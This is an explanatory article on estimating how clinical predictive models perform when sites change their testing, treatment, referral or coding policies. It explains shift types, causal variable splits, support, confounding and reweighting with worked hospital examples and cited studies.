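# Testing how a predictive model will perform when treatment or site policies change

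## What a policy shift is and why a standard test set misses it

A policy shift is a change in how the people at a site decide whom to test, treat or refer, or what to write down, while the population they serve stays the same. The site can be a hospital, a court or a lender's branch. Policy shifts can affect predictive models because the records they learn from partly depend on those decisions. For example, if a hospital starts testing every patient on arrival, a model can suddenly become less accurate even though the patient population hasn't changed. Policy-shift testing is a group of methods for estimating the loss of accuracy in advance, using data the site already holds.

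A predictive model uses known facts about a case, called features, to forecast something unknown, called the outcome. Developers fit the model to past cases with recorded outcomes. Most research on policy shifts concerns medicine, where the features might be age, vital signs and laboratory results, and the outcome might be a disease or death.

### Loss, test sets and distributions

To score a model, developers choose a loss, which measures how wrong a single prediction is. Squared error is a common choice for probability forecasts. If the model gives a 47% chance of disease to a patient who has it, the loss is (1 − 0.47)² = 0.28. If the patient is healthy, the loss is 0.47² = 0.22. A perfect forecast has a loss of zero, and the average loss over many cases measures the model's performance.

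Developers set aside a held-out test set of cases at the start and compute that average on it once the model is finished. They do not use the training cases because a flexible model can nearly memorise them.

The test-set average estimates the expected loss under a probability distribution P, which gives every kind of case that could turn up and the share of cases of each kind. The expected loss is the average loss over cases from P, written E_P[ℓ(Y, M(X))], where X is the features, Y the outcome, M the model and ℓ the loss. Here P describes the cases at one site in one period.

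A conditional distribution gives the shares within a subgroup. P(disease | order), "the probability of disease given a test order", is the share of tested patients who have the disease. It is easy to confuse with P(order | disease), the share of patients with the disease whom doctors test, which is part of the doctors' testing policy.

### How a testing habit gets into a model

Doctors order a laboratory test when they suspect something, so the order carries information even before the result arrives. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this information using the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals over a year in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of 272 common tests, the presence of an order, regardless of the result, was significantly associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. Tested patients died more often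 than others of the same age, sex and race for 211 of those tests, and less often for the other 22, which included tests typical of routine check-ups. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

Agniel and colleagues found that 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count from a 4 am test survived. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when the count was abnormal: 93.0% survived with a low count and 91.4% with a high one. Their explanation is that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Inpatients have most of the early-morning tests, but this difference in clinical setting accounted for only part of the gap.

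Sicker patients also have more data in their records. Among 10,000 patients who had anaesthetic care, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results in the sickest group they compared as in the healthiest. A model can predict complications better than chance from the timing of measurements alone. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a model on 39 routine measurements and then tested a version that had access only to the number and spacing of the days with measurements. The full model reached an AUROC of 0.734, and the version without laboratory values reached 0.649. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who will have the complication above a random patient who won't, and 0.5 is chance.

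None of this is a mistake on the model's part. The order is real evidence, and using it makes the forecasts better wherever the habit holds. The trouble lies in what the evidence depends on, and an invented hospital makes the dependence easy to see. It has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with a certain disease. Doctors test 80 of the diseased patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, which makes 170 tests. A very crude model that knows only whether a doctor ordered the test will learn this:

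P(disease | order) = P(order | disease) × P(disease) / P(order) = 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.17 = 0.47

The model will forecast a 47% probability of disease for tested patients and, by the same arithmetic, 2.4% for untested ones. Of the three terms on the right, only P(disease) depends on the patients alone, while the other two also depend on the doctors' choices.

Suppose the hospital now tests everyone on arrival. Both P(order | disease) and P(order) become 1, and the share of tested patients who have the disease drops to 10%. The model still forecasts 47%, now for all 1,000 people. Its average loss rises from 0.062 to 0.227, which is worse than the 0.09 from forecasting 10% for everyone. A real model would also use the test results, so its loss would probably rise less, but whatever it had learned from the order would be wrong in the same way.

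### Why the held-out test set stays silent

The same doctors saw the patients in the held-out test set. In another sample of 1,000 patients from the invented hospital before the change, about 47% of those tested have the disease, the forecasts fit, and the loss is about 0.062. A test set ten times larger would estimate that loss more precisely, but it would reveal no more about how the model will perform after the change.

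A second model that ignores the orders and predicts from the biology could also score 0.062. The test set would give no reason to prefer either model, though only the second would keep performing well after the move to universal testing. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, make the same criticism of two more elaborate standard methods, cross-validation, which rotates the held-out cases, and the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times. Both assume that future cases will come from the same distribution as past ones.

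### Policy shifts and the standard kinds of shift

Statisticians already have names for the ways in which a distribution can change. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, set them out with medical examples:

- Covariate shift: the mix of features P(X) changes and P(Y | X) holds, as when a model trained on younger patients meets older ones.
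- Label shift: the frequency of the outcome P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) holds. The disease is more common at the new hospital, but it looks the same in those who have it.
- Concept shift: P(X) holds and P(Y | X) changes, so that the same features now mean something different. A revised treatment protocol can do this.

These three names describe how the data changed, while "policy shift" describes who changed what, so it isn't a fourth category. One hospital can produce any of the three by changing a decision. The table below shows what happens to the crude model from the invented hospital under three such changes.

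| Who gets the test | Patients | Tested | Diseased among tested | Diseased among untested | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whom doctors suspect (the training data) | 1,000 | 170 | 47% | 2.4% | 0.062 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | none left | 0.227 |
| 170 patients picked by lot | 1,000 | 170 | 10% | 10% | 0.118 |
| Patients whom doctors suspect, after family doctors refer twice as many diseased people | 1,100 | 250 | 64% | 4.7% | 0.094 |

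Choosing patients for testing by lottery keeps the share tested at 17% but changes what an order means, which is concept shift. The change in referrals is label shift because disease becomes more common on the wards (18%, up from 10%) while the hospital's doctors still test 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. The town the hospital serves has not changed. (Butler and colleagues would class the referral change as a change in the population, though they warn that their categories overlap.) Testing everyone changes both the distribution of the features and what they mean. Moving from the lottery to testing everyone would be a pure covariate shift. Only the share tested changes, and a model trained under the lottery performs just as well afterwards because the orders it learned from carried no information about disease.

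A change in testing policy is a covariate shift if doctors ordered tests using only facts that the model also has. Usually they know more. They have seen the patient's colour and heard the history, so the order carries information about the disease that the model's other features do not. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) uses an example with four variables (age, disease, test order, test result) to show that the usual assumption that P(Y | X) stays fixed does not hold when the testing policy changes.

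Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, reach the same conclusion by separating the facts that are true of a patient from the facts that someone recorded. Suppose the true facts keep the same distribution and the same relation to the outcome, but staff change when they record things and which things they record. The distribution of the recorded features then changes, and so does their relation to the outcome. An analyst with only the records sees covariate shift and concept shift at once. This can happen within a single hospital. In the intensive-care records that Jeanselme and colleagues studied, patients who were admitted at a weekend and went on to do well had fewer tests than similar weekday patients.

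Policies can also change the recorded outcome, or the stage at which doctors detect a disease. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. A careless reader of the records could mistake this increase for an epidemic. Butler and colleagues consider wider screening for lung cancer. Doctors would find some tumours before the patient had lost much weight, so weight loss would become a weaker sign of the disease in the data.

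The right remedy depends on the cause, which the pattern in the numbers does not identify. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the input data differ and apply the standard correction, giving more weight to the training cases that resemble the new patients. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the measurements need to be calibrated.

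### What a second site can and cannot settle

Testing the model at a second site is worth doing whenever possible, because a real site brings changes that nobody thought to simulate. But a fall in accuracy there has many possible causes. *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing*, a 2022 article on the reuse of laboratory data, describes first-line care as a setting where doctors screen for severe conditions with a restricted set of tests and mostly get normal results, while specialists in academic hospitals order a wide range of tests and get many abnormal ones. When a model moves between these settings, the patients and the testing habits change at the same time.

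In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) found that observation patterns improved forecasts at the home institution but brought no clear benefit across 204 other hospitals. Pike noted that populations, variables and measurement practices can all change together between sites. When Lübberstedt and colleagues tested their cancer model on an American critical-care database, its AUROC for fungal infections fell from 0.75 to 0.56. Testing habits may have contributed, but the patients and the coding of diagnoses also differed, and the losses tended to follow the differences in coding.

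A good result at a second site is also hard to interpret. If its doctors order tests much as the first site's doctors do, the model will pass, but we will learn little about how it would perform at a third hospital that tests everyone. Collecting data from sites that cover the range of policies would fix this in principle, but Subbaswamy and colleagues say this is often prohibitively expensive and sometimes impossible. They give the example of lending, where no ethical study could force customers to change their spending habits. Few public datasets cover many sites, and Jeanselme and colleagues describe eICU, which covers many American intensive-care units, as a rare exception.

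### Where the idea came from

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) describes a version of this problem in economics. It argues against using large statistical models of the economy to compare government policies. The equations in those models summarise how firms and households behaved under past policies. People base their behaviour partly on policy, so a new policy changes the relationships those equations describe.

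His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's account, producers who see their own price rise cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising, so they produce more when prices are higher than they expected. As long as average inflation is steady, the data show an apparently reliable trade-off between inflation and output. If a government then raises inflation permanently, producers come to expect it, and the extra output disappears. Lucas granted that the models forecast well in the short run but denied that this was any evidence for their policy comparisons, and the same objection applies to a held-out test set.

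Lucas worried that everyone adapts to a new policy, so almost any relationship in the data may change. But a policy-shift test changes one decision and holds everything else fixed. If patients or staff respond to the new rule in ways the test leaves out, Lucas's critique applies to the test as well.

The mathematics came from distributionally robust optimization, the study of how to make good decisions when the probabilities are uncertain. The analyst specifies a set of distributions that might be true and picks the decision with the best worst-case expected result across that set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much a newsvendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

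Subbaswamy and colleagues turned this into a test that leaves the model unchanged and estimates how badly it would perform under the worst distribution in the set. Earlier versions of the set let all the data, or all the features, shift, so the worst case could simply be a different population. When they searched for the worst covariate shift for a real diagnostic model, the patients' ages changed substantially, which did not happen when they let only how doctors ordered tests change. In their version, the user specifies which variables may shift and which must not, and the test estimates the worst case from existing data. This is possible because doctors sometimes depart from their habits. Those in the invented hospital missed 20 diseased patients and tested 90 healthy ones, and these cases give some evidence of how the model would perform with other doctors.

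They designed their experiments with an outside reviewer in mind, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, that has a finished model and one dataset and wants to know which testing practices would make the model unsafe. The reviewer could send the model back for more work or attach a warning label about where not to use it. The agency helped fund the research with an award of $97,144, though the paper carries the usual notice that its contents are not the agency's official views.

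## Choosing which policy to vary and what to hold fixed

A policy-shift test starts with a list of the decisions that could change while the population stays the same. In a hospital, these normally include ordering tests, giving treatments, referring and admitting patients, filling in the record and coding diagnoses. Hospitals differ on all of these, sometimes widely.

### An inventory of policies

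Test ordering is the standard example. In *Electrolyte Testing Variability Among Critically Ill Children With Viral Bronchiolitis*, Snyder, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined 23,776 intensive-care stays by children under two with a common lung infection. The share of stays with at least one electrolyte test, which measures salts in the blood, ranged from 47% to 100% across 43 American hospitals, though the hospitals with the highest shares may have had few cases. Sicker children had more tests, but after adjustment for severity, length of stay and other recorded characteristics, differences between hospitals accounted for 32% of the variation in testing. The two hospitals in the experiments by Subbaswamy and colleagues belong to one network and serve similar patients, yet their test-ordering rates were 11% and 23%.

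Ordering can also change abruptly at a single site. In June 2024 a manufacturer announced a shortage of bottles for blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the bloodstream. Stanford's hospital added a warning to its ordering screen and blocked most repeat cultures within 72 hours. *Effective mitigation of blood culture bottle shortage with diagnostic stewardship interventions* (Hudson, Rodriguez Nava and colleagues, 2025) reports that median weekly orders fell from 861 to 692, while the share of positive cultures rose from 7.1% to 8.4%. An order was therefore slightly better evidence of infection than before. A teaching hospital in Philadelphia went further and allowed only one set of cultures per patient every 24 hours from 26 June to 23 December, according to *Outcomes Associated with the 2024 Blood Culture Shortage* (Ladines-Lim, Cressman and colleagues, 2026). *Turning Crisis into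 Opportunity* (Green, Ryder and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2024 poll of 202 members of an infectious-disease network, in which 64% said their hospital had limited supplies and 32% said the shortage had not affected theirs.

Treatment varies at least as much. Guidelines for septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection, suggest steroids but leave doctors considerable discretion. *Variation in Corticosteroid Prescribing Practices for Patients With Septic Shock* (Soni, Minturn and colleagues, 2025) studied 26 intensive-care units in one Pennsylvania health system. The share of patients who received early steroids ranged from 9.5% to 46.2% across units. Among doctors with at least ten such patients, it ranged from 2.9% to 83.3%.

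Some decisions determine where a patient goes. After emergency surgery for bowel cancer in England, patients go either straight to critical care or to an ordinary ward. Blake, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of direct transfer to critical care on mortality*, found that the middle half of 139 hospitals sent between 44.6% and 72.4% of them straight to critical care. Referral rules can change too. Lawanaskol, Patumanond and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Retinopathy of Prematurity in Thailand*, used data from 681 infants at two hospitals to build a model that predicts an eye disease in premature babies. The hospital that supplied 637 of the infants changed its policy on consulting eye specialists after data collection ended.

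Changes in record-keeping can alter a model's inputs even when patients' care stays the same. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider whose records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. According to public data, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many people had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a football stadium, without the provider being told.

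Policies on diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing and statistics, can also change. In October 2015, American hospitals switched from ICD-9 codes to their successor, ICD-10. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tracks a model trained on patients up to the end of 2013. The model's accuracy in predicting heart failure and stroke declined gradually at first, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015.

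Courts and banks have policies of the same kind. New Jersey nearly eliminated cash bail in January 2017, which changed who waited for trial in jail. A bank changes its policy when it raises or lowers the minimum credit score for a loan.

### Whether the policy can affect the model

A policy matters to a model only if the decisions it governs affect the model's inputs or something its performance score depends on. To check this, the analyst can go through the features and the outcome one at a time and ask whether the recorded value would be different if staff had made another decision about the same person.

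A policy change would obviously affect test orders and test results, but its effect on other features is easier to miss. The Thai model uses the number of days an infant has spent on oxygen before the first eye examination. Doctors request that examination once they consider the infant stable, so Lawanaskol and colleagues note that the count reflects the waiting time as well as the illness. A hospital that examined infants later could record more days of oxygen for the same infant.

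The outcome needs the same check. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, shifted over time for delirium and sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. The labels for both conditions came from discharge codes. The researchers suspect changes in coding, though they did not analyse the cause thoroughly, and they expect labels based on laboratory values to be more stable. (Those labels still require someone to order the test.)

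A code can also change because of a decision made before coding. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* found that the strongest predictor of correct coding was whether a doctor had written the word "sepsis" in the chart. It cites a review of 100 patients in which the word appeared in all 27 correctly coded charts and in only 3 of the 73 that coders had missed. A hospital that taught its doctors to write the word more often would change the labels even if its coding rules stayed the same.

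A policy may also determine whose outcomes are observed. The Thai hospitals know the eye status only of infants sent for screening. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

If every answer is no, the policy cannot change the average loss, so there is nothing to test. Thams and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts disease from age alone. Its loss is the same under every testing policy, but it misses any information the test results could have added.

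### Splitting the variables into W, Z and V

For a policy that can affect the model, the analyst has to say exactly what changes. Subbaswamy and colleagues do this by putting every variable in the dataset, including the outcome, into one of three groups. W contains the mutable variables, the ones the policy sets. Z contains the immutable variables, on which the policy depends and whose distribution the test holds fixed. V contains everything else. The distribution of the data then breaks into three factors:

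P = P(V | W, Z) × P(W | Z) × P(Z)

From right to left, the three factors describe the people, what staff decide about people of each kind, and what happens afterward. A policy-shift test replaces the middle factor, P(W | Z), with a new policy, Q(W | Z), and keeps the other two fixed. In the sepsis experiments, Z is the patient's demographics and disease status, W is whether a doctor orders a laboratory test, and V includes the test result.

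Performance under the new policy is then a weighted average:

Expected loss under Q = Σ P(z) × Q(w | z) × μ(w, z), summed over all values of w and z

Here μ(w, z) is the model's average loss on cases with characteristics z and decision w. The analyst supplies Q and estimates the other two terms from existing data. In the invented hospital, where 10% of patients have the disease, the crude model's loss is 0.280 on a tested patient with the disease and 0.221 on one without it. If doctors test everyone, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.280 + 0.90 × 0.221 = 0.227, the same figure as before.

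Disease status belongs in Z, among the things a testing decision depends on, even though doctors order the test because they don't know whether the patient has the disease. They respond to signs that the disease produces, and the order does not make anyone ill. If the analyst instead puts the order in W, nothing in Z and the disease in V, the calculation holds P(disease | order) at 47% while raising the share of tested patients to 100%. Universal testing then wrongly appears to increase the number of diseased patients from 100 to about 470, and the crude model's forecast of 47% looks perfectly calibrated.

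The table shows one reasonable split for each of several policies. The outcome belongs in Z if it already exists when staff make the decision, as an undiagnosed disease does, and in V if it comes later.

| Policy | W (the policy sets it) | Z (held fixed) | V (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ordering | Whether a doctor orders the test | Age, history, disease status | Test result |
| Steroids for septic shock | Whether the patient gets them early | Age, severity before the decision | Later blood pressure, survival |
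| Critical care after surgery | Direct transfer or ordinary ward | Age, other illnesses, tumour stage, condition before surgery | Later measurements, survival |
| Asking about vaccination | Whether staff record the answer | True vaccination status, age, disease status | The entry in the record |
| Diagnosis coding | Which code the coder assigns | The illness, its severity, the wording of the notes | Labels built from the codes |
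| Bail | Release or detention | Charge, age, criminal record | Whether the defendant returns to court |

The same method can test other kinds of shift if the variables are split differently. If Z is empty and W contains demographics and medical history, it tests how the model would perform if the hospital served different patients. If Z is empty and W contains all the features, it tests how the model would perform under covariate shift.

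### Record-keeping and missingness shift

The vaccination row differs from the others because part of Z, the true vaccination status, may be absent from the dataset. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of change missingness shift. Let X be the true features, Y the outcome, and ξ a vector with one entry per feature, equal to 1 if the feature's value reaches the record and 0 if it does not. The record contains each feature in X multiplied by its entry in ξ, so a lost value appears as a zero. Missingness shift occurs when two sites, or two periods at one site, have the same joint distribution P(X, Y) but different distributions of ξ. In the notation above, W is ξ, Z is X and Y together, and V is the visible record.

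The zeros are a problem because they mark a missing entry, which doesn't always mean the person was unvaccinated. At the provider with the vaccination records, 59.5% of adults had no entry. If these adults resembled the rest of their region, between 59% and 84% of those without an entry had been vaccinated. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, a blank would soon mean something close to "unvaccinated", and a model trained on the old blanks would give the new ones the wrong weight.

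Missingness shift, a change in which values go unrecorded, is easier to handle if the record flags missing values instead of letting them look like a "no". Zhou and colleagues prove that it is then a covariate shift, provided that recording depends only on chance or on features that staff always record. Patients with the same visible entries and flags have the same probability of the outcome at both sites. Without the flags, the change is neither covariate shift nor label shift. In one of their constructions, two features carry identical information, but one is almost always missing at the first site and the other is almost always missing at the second. The best linear model from the first site relies on the feature that is usually missing at the second, so its error there approaches that of guessing the average outcome for everyone. In another construction, the error can exceed that of guessing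 by any factor.

### When the replacement stands for a real policy change

The arithmetic for replacing P(W | Z) works for any split, even a nonsensical one, but whether the result describes a hospital with a new policy depends on which variables cause which. A causal graph shows this with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, with no loops. In the laboratory example from Thams and colleagues, arrows run from age to disease, from age and disease to the test order, and from the order and disease to the test result.

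Age and disease are the "parents" of the order, and the testing policy is the rule for how the order depends on them. A new policy replaces this rule and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. So Z must contain what the decision depends on and nothing that the decision causes. The test result must be excluded because any patient with a result must have had an order, so if Z included the result, the policy could not vary for those patients.

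Subbaswamy and colleagues prove two versions of this condition. Proposition 2 assumes that no unrecorded fact influences two or more of the recorded variables. If Z is all the variables that a single decision W does not influence, directly or through others, then replacing P(W | Z) amounts to changing the rule that produces W. The proof uses a standard property of causal graphs, which is that once the parents of W are known, the other variables in Z provide no more information about W. The analyst can therefore add variables to Z without harm as long as they come before the decision.

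Proposition 3 allows for unrecorded causes. A two-headed arrow in the graph joins two recorded variables that share an unrecorded cause. Starting from W, the analyst collects every variable reachable through two-headed arrows alone, then adds the parents of W and of everything collected. If Z is this set, called the Markov blanket of W, the replacement again corresponds to a change in the rule. Suppose doctors order more tests for patients who look frail. Frailty isn't recorded, but frail patients also have more past admissions. Past admissions then belong in Z, along with their recorded causes. If the unrecorded fact also affects something that the decision influences, such as the test result, the blanket can't be used as Z because it would include the result, which has to stay out.

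Thams and colleagues show what goes wrong with a non-causal split. Their example puts the test order in W and disease status in Z but leaves age in V, although doctors consider age when they order tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 200 patients with the disease are over 65, and that doctors test 60 of the older patients and 20 of the younger ones. Then 75% of those tested are over 65. To model universal testing, the calculation applies that 75% to all 200 patients and gets 150 people over 65 instead of 100, but testing more patients cannot change their ages. Thams and colleagues point out that one can still compute a worst-case loss for a shift like this, but it does not describe any real change in testing.

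Moving age into Z fixes the problem. The new policy can even depend on facts that the old one did not use. If doctors have never considered age and the hospital plans to test everyone over 65, the new policy adds an arrow from age to the order. Thams and colleagues allow this as long as the new arrow does not create a loop.

### Checking that nothing else moves

Real changes rarely involve only one factor. Jeanselme and colleagues used weekend admissions as a natural experiment in testing habits, but patients admitted at weekends also have worse outcomes.

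One check is how much of an apparent difference in policy remains after adjustment for patient characteristics. *Temporal trends and practice variation of paediatric diagnostic tests in primary care* compared 1,464 practices, where testing rates ranged from 0 to 2,249 tests per 1,000 child-years. After adjustment for age, gender and deprivation, the range was 424 to 732. Most of the raw spread was therefore not a difference in policy, and some practices had as few as 11 child-years of data. *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission* examined patients on ventilators at 546 Japanese hospitals. Hospitals accounted for 82.2% of the variation in who went to intensive care, both before and after adjustment for patient characteristics. Adjustment for hospital characteristics, such as whether they had intensive-care beds, removed nearly all of the variation between hospitals.

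A sudden change at one site allows a rougher check. Multiplying the Stanford medians gives about 61 positive blood cultures a week before the intervention and 58 afterwards. We would expect this if roughly the same number of patients had infections and doctors had mostly stopped ordering cultures that would have been negative. An analyst who knows of a second change in advance can include it. The method of Thams and colleagues can replace several factors together, such as the age distribution and the testing policy.

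The factor P(V | W, Z) must also stay the same, meaning that the same decision about the same kind of patient has the same consequences under the new policy. Universal testing could break this assumption by overloading the laboratory, so that results arrive too late for the model to use. Jeanselme and colleagues include an arrow from the observation process to the outcome in their causal graph, because closer observation may change what happens to a patient, for example by leading to earlier treatment. If a site has already used two policies, the analyst can compare V between the two periods among cases with the same W and Z. If test results differ for patients with the same age, disease status and order, either the consequences have changed or Z omits a relevant variable.

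### Support

The weighted average needs a value of μ(w, z) for every combination that the new policy would produce, and these values can be estimated only from cases where the combination has already occurred. This requirement, called support, means that P(w | z) must be above zero wherever Q(w | z) is. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some intensive care events never happen in an emergency department.

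Blake and colleagues show how to check support by using 17 recorded characteristics to estimate each patient's probability of going straight to critical care. The estimates ranged from 0.067 to 0.997. Even the least likely patients had about a 1 in 15 chance of a direct transfer, so a forecast for a policy of transferring everyone would have some evidence for every kind of patient. A forecast for a policy of transferring nobody would be much less reliable, because only about 3 in 1,000 patients at the top of the range did not go straight to critical care.

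A strictly enforced rule leaves few or no records of the cases it forbids. If the Philadelphia hospital enforced its limit without exception, its records from those months contain no patient with two sets of cultures in a day, and they cannot be used to test how a model would perform once the limit ended. Stanford let doctors override its block, and repeat cultures within 72 hours fell from 6.9% to 4.6%, which leaves some cases to learn from. In Japan, 346 of the 546 hospitals had no intensive-care beds, and they transferred only 0.5% of their ventilated patients elsewhere on the day ventilation began. No amount of data from one of those hospitals would support a forecast about admitting such patients to an intensive-care unit of its own. Similarly, a lender that rejects every applicant below a minimum credit score has no repayment records for those applicants.

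Support also limits how many variables the analyst can include in Z. Each added variable makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer similar cases that received the other decision.

### Hidden confounders

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded fact that influences both the decision and what follows from it. It is often the severity of the illness. In the study by Soni and colleagues, 45.7% of the patients who received early steroids died in hospital, compared with 32.5% of the others, although randomized trials suggest that steroids reduce short-term deaths. The treated patients were sicker to begin with. In England, patients who went straight to critical care had 3.16 times the odds of dying within 90 days. After adjustment for the 17 characteristics, the ratio was 1.16, and the data were compatible with no difference. If the hospitals had not recorded those characteristics, an analyst could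 easily have forecast that sending everyone to critical care would cause many more deaths.

Coding has the same problem. *Identifying acute kidney injury in children* found that English hospitals had coded only 19.7% of 6,272 episodes, and that the odds of a code were 8.6 times higher for the most severe stage than for the mildest. A forecast for a policy of coding every case would give too much weight to severe cases unless Z included the stage.

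Suppose that at each of two sites, half of the sick patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Site A tests only the severe cases, and its model detects 90% of them. The model would detect 60% of the mild cases if they were tested. Site B tests everyone, so the model detects 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% of sick patients there. Using site A's 90% as the estimate for site B would therefore be 15 percentage points too high.

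An analyst at site A wants to forecast that number, but nobody has recorded severity, so Z contains only disease status. Half of the sick patients at site A had the test, so the calculation counts each of them as two patients at site B. This reweighting cannot help because all of those tested patients are severe, and the forecast is 90%. A larger sample would make the analyst more confident in this forecast, but the forecast would still be wrong.

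The table adds a second version of site A, where doctors also test one mild case in ten.

| Whom site A tests | Severity in the record? | Forecast for site B | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases only | No | 90% | 75% |
| Severe cases only | Yes | None possible for mild cases | 75% |
| Severe cases and 10% of mild cases | No | 87% | 75% |
| Severe cases and 10% of mild cases | Yes | 75% | 75% |

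When only severe cases have the test, recording severity reveals that the data lack support for mild cases, a gap that would otherwise cause an unnoticed error. The record alone is not enough to produce a forecast. To get the right answer, site A also needs a few tested mild cases, each weighted to count as ten.

The analyst cannot tell from site A's data alone whether a hidden confounder exists, and has to ask doctors what they look at when they order the test and check whether all of it is recorded. The most useful cases are those where the decision depended on something unrelated to the patient, such as who was on duty. Health researchers call this kind of inconsistency unwarranted variation and try to eliminate it. *Reducing Unwarranted Variation in Emergency Department Laboratory Test Ordering* describes it as still substantial across hospitals and clinicians. It is hard to identify,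 though. Snyder and colleagues could not tell how much of the variation in electrolyte tests was unwarranted, because they had no record of why doctors ordered the tests.

Site A's data can still put a range on the model's accuracy under universal testing without any assumption about the untested patients. Half of site A's sick patients were tested, and the model recognises 90% of them. It could recognise anywhere from none to all of the untested half, so under universal testing it would recognise between 45% and 95% of all sick patients at the site.

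## Estimating performance under one specified policy

Sometimes the analyst knows the new policy or can make a reasonable guess at it. A hospital may have announced a cut in laboratory testing, or a developer may want to sell a model to a hospital that tests far fewer patients than the one where the model was trained. The analyst then estimates the model's average loss under that policy from records collected under the current one. The usual method is to reweight the records so that cases that would be more common under the new policy count for more.

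### The reweighting formula

As before, the expected loss under a new policy Q is Σ P(z) × Q(w | z) × μ(w, z). Multiplying and dividing each term by P(w | z), the present policy, gives

Expected loss under Q = Σ P(z) × P(w | z) × [Q(w | z) / P(w | z)] × μ(w, z)

The first two factors are the share of existing records with characteristics z and decision w. The sum is therefore an average over existing records, with one extra factor on each:

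Expected loss under Q = average over existing records of (density ratio × loss)

The density ratio, the term in brackets, is the probability of a decision under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose doctors now test 40% of a certain kind of patient and will soon test 20%. Each tested patient of that kind gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, and each untested one gets 0.80 / 0.60 ≈ 1.33. The factors P(Z) and P(V | W, Z) are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the analyst has to model only the decision, even if V contains complex data such as a scan.

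In practice there are five steps:

1. Fit the present policy P(W | Z) on the test records. If there are only a few kinds of patient, counting is enough. Otherwise this takes a logistic regression or a machine-learning model. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, warn against reusing a policy fitted to the model's training data, where doctors may have decided differently.
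2. Write down the new policy Q(W | Z), with a probability for every kind of patient.
3. Give each record the weight Q / P for the decision that staff actually made.
4. Multiply each loss by its weight and average the results. Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This adds a bias that is usually negligible in large samples, though Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, caution that it can matter in small ones.
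5. Bootstrap the whole procedure. Draw a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, and repeat steps 1 to 4, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval. Step 1 belongs inside the loop because the fitted policy is itself uncertain.

The weights should average about 1 within each kind of patient. If they don't, either the fitted policy is wrong or some decisions are too rare in the sample.

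Thams and colleagues note that the method needs only the loss on each case, not access to the model. A company could keep its model secret and give a regulator a spreadsheet with each patient's Z, W and loss. For changes in treatment policy, Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023) prove in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* that the performance estimate remains valid even if the model is wrong about how the outcome depends on the features.

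### Shifting a policy on the log-odds scale

"Far fewer patients" is not yet a policy, because Q needs a probability for every kind of patient. Subtracting 20 percentage points from each probability would fail for patients whom doctors now test 10% of the time. Thams and colleagues shift the log-odds instead. If p is the probability of a test, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The new policy adds a number δ, the shift parameter, to every patient's log-odds. This multiplies the odds by e^δ:

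New probability = e^δ p / (e^δ p + 1 − p)

Testing becomes less likely when δ is negative and more likely when it is positive. The shifted probability always stays between 0 and 1, and the patients doctors were most likely to test remain the most likely to be tested. Thams and colleagues justify the log-odds scale using two events with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.6. Adding 0.1 to both probabilities would make the first event about a thousand times as likely but raise the second only from 0.6 to 0.7. The log-odds shift that raises 0.6 to 0.7 raises 0.0001 only to about 0.00016.

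Most people find log-odds hard to interpret, but an analyst can choose a target testing rate, which determines δ. Thams and colleagues prove that the overall rate always rises with δ, so only one δ produces a given rate, and a computer can find it by trial and error. Kim (2025), in *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift*, sets δ in the same way for treatment rates. Some rates can't be reached with any δ. For example, if doctors always test a particular 5% of patients, no δ will bring the overall rate down to 5%.

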